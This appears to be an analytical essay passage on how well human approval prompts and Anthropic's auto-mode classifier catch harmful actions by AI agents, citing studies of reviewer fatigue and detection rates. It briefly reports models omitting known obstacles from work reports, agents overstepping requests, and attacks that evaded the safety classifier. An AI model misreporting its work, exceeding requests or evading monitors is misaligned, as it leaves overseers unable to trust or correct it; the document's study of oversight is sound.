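The harm that confirmations prevent depends on what users do with them. Take Operator's 5% rate of serious errors, and assume that it asks about 92% of them and that every refusal holds. In 1,000 tasks, an attentive user who catches 90% of the errors they see and a distracted one who catches 30% would do as follows:

| | Attentive user | Distracted user |
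|---|---|---|
| Serious errors | 50 | 50 |
| Errors the agent asks about | 46 | 46 |
| Errors the user stops | 41.4 | 13.8 |
| Errors that get through | 8.6 | 36.2 |
| Share of harm stopped | 83% | 28% |

The detection rates are invented, though Anthropic has published data on how carefully people check such requests. The user also depends on the agent to describe its work honestly. According to OpenAI's November 2026 system card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. If an agent leaves out such obstacles when it asks for approval, even an attentive user may approve something they would otherwise have refused.

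With coverage already at 92%, OpenAI has little to gain from making the agent ask more often. For the distracted user, raising coverage to 100% would stop only 1.2 more errors per 1,000 tasks. Raising detection from 30% to 40%, perhaps with clearer questions or fewer needless ones, would stop 4.6 more.

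## Anthropic: whether people check what they approve

An approval prompt doesn't protect users who say yes without reading it. Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of the prompts they see. Most of what the agent proposes is harmless, so this rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But when 1,053 testers each saw a clearly dangerous command in one of these prompts, only 13.6% refused it. People did better in other experiments, where errors were more common, but they still missed many.

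### What Claude Code asks its users

Anthropic's *Configure permissions* explains that Claude Code can read files without asking but normally needs approval to edit them or to run a shell command that could change something. The prompt for a command shows a short description and the command itself, then asks whether to proceed. In Anthropic's example, the description is "Run the test suite" and the command is `npm test`. The user can answer yes, no, or "Yes, and don't ask again", and some prompts also offer to switch to an automatic mode.

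When a user chooses "Don't ask again" for a shell command, Claude Code saves a rule that also applies to later sessions in the same project, whereas permission to edit files lapses when the session ends. A rule for `git log *` only lets the agent look through a project's history, but a rule for `git *` lets it run any git command, including those that destroy work. Users can also write rules that always ask or always block. Claude Code applies these rules outside the model, so the agent can't lose them.

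The prompt shows the command the agent will run, but the user may still not know what the command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a review of 290 reports about agents and users' files, gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. Uninformative prompts were a factor in 31 of the reports, and users letting everything run without prompts was a factor in 80.

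### Permission in the browser

Anthropic's browser agent, Claude in Chrome, can ask users to approve a plan instead of individual commands. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, the manual mode starts with a plan that lists the websites Claude will use and its approach. Once the user approves the plan, Claude works within it on its own, but asks again before sensitive steps such as downloading a file.

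On some websites, Claude needs permission for every action. The user can approve a single step with "Allow this action" or give standing permission with "Always allow actions on this site". Even with standing permission, Claude asks before it downloads a file, enters potentially sensitive information or grants an authorisation. Changing a price isn't on that list, so a lamp seller who chose "Always allow" for their shop's admin pages would probably see no prompt before the wrong prices went live.

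The guide also rules out some actions, including purchases and permanent deletions, regardless of what the user has approved. Most people no longer start in manual mode, since Anthropic has made automatic approval the default in the browser side panel.

### What a 97% approval rate means

In March 2026 Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Neither post gives the number of users or prompts, so the rise could reflect different users, better proposals or less attention.

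Anthropic thinks such a high approval rate suggests that many users approve requests by reflex. It points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, but only 3% of individual permission requests. This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, since people often reject a plan because they would prefer a different approach, and few have strong feelings about how an agent runs a test.

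Suppose an agent makes 1,000 proposals, of which 20 are harmful. Four reviewers might handle them like this:

| Reviewer | Harmful proposals refused | Harmless proposals refused | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 20 | 0 | 98% |
| Catches everything but is slightly too cautious | 20 | 10 | 97% |
| Refuses only the wrong things | 0 | 30 | 97% |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 100% |

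In general,

approval rate = 1 − e·s − (1 − e)·f

where e and s are the harmful share and detection, as before, and f is the share of harmless proposals that the reviewer wrongly refuses. If e is 2%, the difference between perfect detection and none at all moves the approval rate by only two percentage points. To measure detection, researchers have to know which proposals are harmful, which usually means planting the errors themselves.

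Users' settings are better evidence that people find the prompts tiresome. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule by hand allowing some shell commands to run without approval. Anthropic found that 5% allow any command, and another 43% allow a program such as Python to run anything, which is nearly as permissive. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts off, so coverage in those sessions is close to zero however attentive the user is.

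Software practitioners interviewed and surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when short of time. The study concludes that repeated approval may be a sign of habit or fatigue rather than growing trust.

### How supervision changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) looked at how people supervise Claude Code as they get used to it. Among users with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran with every action approved automatically. By 750 sessions, that had risen to over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. (A turn is one stretch of work, from when Claude starts until it stops.)

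Anthropic interprets this as experienced users no longer approving each step and instead watching the agent, stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but users aren't necessarily interrupting to stop harm. In a sample of 500,000, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Anthropic adds that experienced users may interrupt more because they take on harder tasks. People who never came to trust the agent may also have given up before their 750th session. An interruption can also come too late, as it would have for PocketOS.

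The study also covered 998,481 actions by agents that other companies had built on Claude. About 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8%, or roughly 8,000, appeared to be irreversible. A person was involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% of those on the most complex, where a mistake is presumably harder to spot.

Claude estimated these figures by judging each action from its context. When Anthropic checked the method, Claude sometimes found human involvement where there was none, so Anthropic treats the figures on human involvement as upper bounds. But a company may review its agent's work in a system that Anthropic can't see. The sample comes from one company's models in late 2025 and early 2026, and nearly half of it is software engineering, where people can usually undo a bad edit. The 0.8% would also leave out many costly actions, such as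 setting a wrong price, which would probably count as reversible.

### One dangerous command in each session

To test whether people notice dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They did coding work in an environment set up for the study, and knew they were being evaluated but not what the evaluation was about. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The vendor recorded each tester's answer, and only 143 testers refused the command.

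Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but the drop may also partly reflect which testers reached 50 prompts, if those who clicked quickly were more likely to get that far.

The testers also had nothing of their own to lose. A developer whose customers depend on the database would surely look harder at a command to delete it. But people who know they are being evaluated tend to be more careful than usual, so the test could understate or overstate how carefully people check what they approve.

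The approval gate in the earlier example broke even at a detection rate of just under 7%. It would gain $0.93 per proposal at a rate of 17% in the morning, but would lose money if the rate fell to 5% by the afternoon.

### What a better prompt adds

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests whether people catch more problems when the approval prompt includes more information. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`, then asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient is right and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request looks wrong.

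They gave 80 volunteers 12 proposals each, half of them harmful, and divided the volunteers equally among four versions of the prompt:

| What the reviewer saw | Harmful proposals refused | Harmless proposals approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 45.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact inputs as well | 56.7% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's original restrictions and a full log as well | 67.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
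| The same facts, with a summary of the combined effect | 75.8% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

In the invoice scenario, reviewers read in the summary that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and was about to send it to the auditor, but not whether this broke the rules. Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The summary itself seems to have helped a little more, but with 20 people in each group, the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance.

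If the rates in the table's first and last rows held for 1,000 proposals, 20 of them harmful, the fuller prompt would stop about six more harmful actions, but reviewers would also wrongly refuse about 57 more harmless ones and spend nearly five more hours reviewing. They would probably catch a smaller share of the harmful actions than reviewers did in the experiment, where half of the proposals were harmful, because finding problems less often would give them less reason to keep looking.

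Explanations can even mislead. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies, each with 12 people, on an agent that works in a web browser. One participant, who was ordering a pizza with side dishes, believed the agent's log, which listed three items in the cart when there were only two. In the last study, people found errors faster with a redesigned display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. However, their final judgments were not meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. Twelve people are too few to rule out a modest gain in accuracy, but the extra confidence is a worrying sign for any product that attaches reasons to its suggestions,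 as Amazon's Seller Assistant does.

Confidence was a poor guide in a larger study too. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people build small Python programs with a coding agent. Each person did six tasks, and in two of them the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied tests didn't catch. Participants knew that the tests covered only the basics. They fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases, or 39%. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the finished program at four or five out of five.

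Skill and time made more difference. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects and beginners fixed 17%, while experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't, although some of the extra time may have gone into the repair.

Participants seemed to check more carefully after a visible failure, but only briefly. When a task with an obvious error came just before one with a hidden defect, they caught 12 of 24 hidden defects. When a task without errors came in between, they caught 1 of 11. The second group had only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. The general problem is much older than AI agents. Dissanayake and colleagues trace it to work on the "ironies of automation" by Bainbridge, who pointed out that automating routine work turns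 people into supervisors while taking away the practice they need to step in.

### Whether fewer prompts help

People might tire less of prompts if they saw fewer of them. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested two ways of reducing the number of prompts with 113 Americans who don't work in software. The participants supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions involving email, travel and personal data. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

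One group had to review all 18 actions and blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones. For another group, a model let eight harmless actions through and asked about the other ten, including all seven unrequested ones. That group blocked 53.9%. Removing most of the prompts about harmless actions didn't lead people to block more of the unrequested ones. But participants took only about 11 minutes to finish the study, hardly long enough to get tired, so the result is weak evidence about a full working day.

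The remaining group wrote standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never allow" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They saw about 11 prompts on average and blocked only 40% of the unrequested actions. The rules themselves caused few of these failures, because people chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead, people had approved 133 at a prompt.

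Yan can't explain why people who wrote rules then approved more. Perhaps setting a policy made them feel that the risk was under control, although all three groups reported a similar sense of control. Some approvals may not have been mistakes. In the group that saw every action, 88% let the agent phone the airport to confirm the flight, which nobody had asked for but many travellers might welcome.

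### A second model in place of the user

Anthropic addresses unread approval prompts with Claude Code's "auto mode", in which a second model, called a classifier, checks risky actions, much as in OpenAI's Auto-review. It blocks those that look dangerous or go beyond what the user asked for. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the documents it has read. The agent therefore can't persuade the classifier to approve an action, and malicious text on a web page can't reach the classifier directly. A fast filter screens each action first, and anything it flags gets a slower check.

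In March Anthropic reported that the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 actions by its employees' agents. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so a person may have caught some of the actions the classifier missed.

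The August experiment was much more favourable to auto mode, which blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, compared with the testers' 13.6%. The testers refused only six commands that auto mode would have allowed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943 of 1,053. An inattentive reviewer adds very little to a good automatic check, at least when the danger is plain from the command.

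Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is less convincing than the experiment, because users chose their own mode. Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves, and if they follow that advice, the riskiest work ends up in the manual group.

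Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, also found attacks that got past the classifier and shared them with Anthropic. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, and its miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. In a separate evaluation by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts to hijack Claude models in auto mode succeeded. But only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Claude models with no permission checks, so nearly all of the resistance came from the models themselves.

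Auto mode became the default on most individual and team plans in August 2026, and Anthropic now lists it as the default for interactive terminal sessions on every plan. Claude Code still goes back to asking the user if the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session.

### Which decisions to leave to people

The best argument for fewer prompts is that users who get too many switch them all off. Anthropic reports that the payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because its engineers, fatigued by prompts, were moving towards bypassing permission checks entirely. Anthropic also opposes rules that would require a person to approve every action, which it expects to "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". Anthropic sells the product that such rules would slow down, but its experiment supports the point.

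*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people still have to supervise agents while they run, because nobody can test every sequence of actions in advance and a review of the finished work misses some errors. This is a good reason to have some check during the work, but it doesn't show that approval by a tired person is the best kind.

A stronger reason to keep people involved is that they have information the classifier lacks. The seller whose agent misplaces a decimal point knows what a lamp costs, and could notice that $4.99 should have been $49.90. The classifier can't detect the error because the agent gets the supplier's list by reading a file, and the classifier doesn't receive the results of file reads. The update also doesn't go beyond the request, since the seller did ask for new prices. The classifier's default rules mostly concern software, such as deleting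 cloud storage or overwriting shared code, and Anthropic's published tests don't measure how well it catches a bad price or advertising budget.

The same is true of decisions that depend on what the user wants. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that people's idea of a correct result often changed as they worked with the agent, so no check written beforehand could have applied the revised idea.

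A seller who uses auto mode can keep a prompt for these decisions by setting an "ask" rule. This is safer than telling Claude in conversation to wait, because compaction can remove that message. A platform can also force a prompt by marking a tool on its MCP server as requiring user interaction. Claude Code then asks the user even in auto mode, and even if the user has a rule allowing that tool. A seller who sees only five such prompts a week is much more likely to notice the lamp at $4.99 than a tester is to notice a problem with their fiftieth command.
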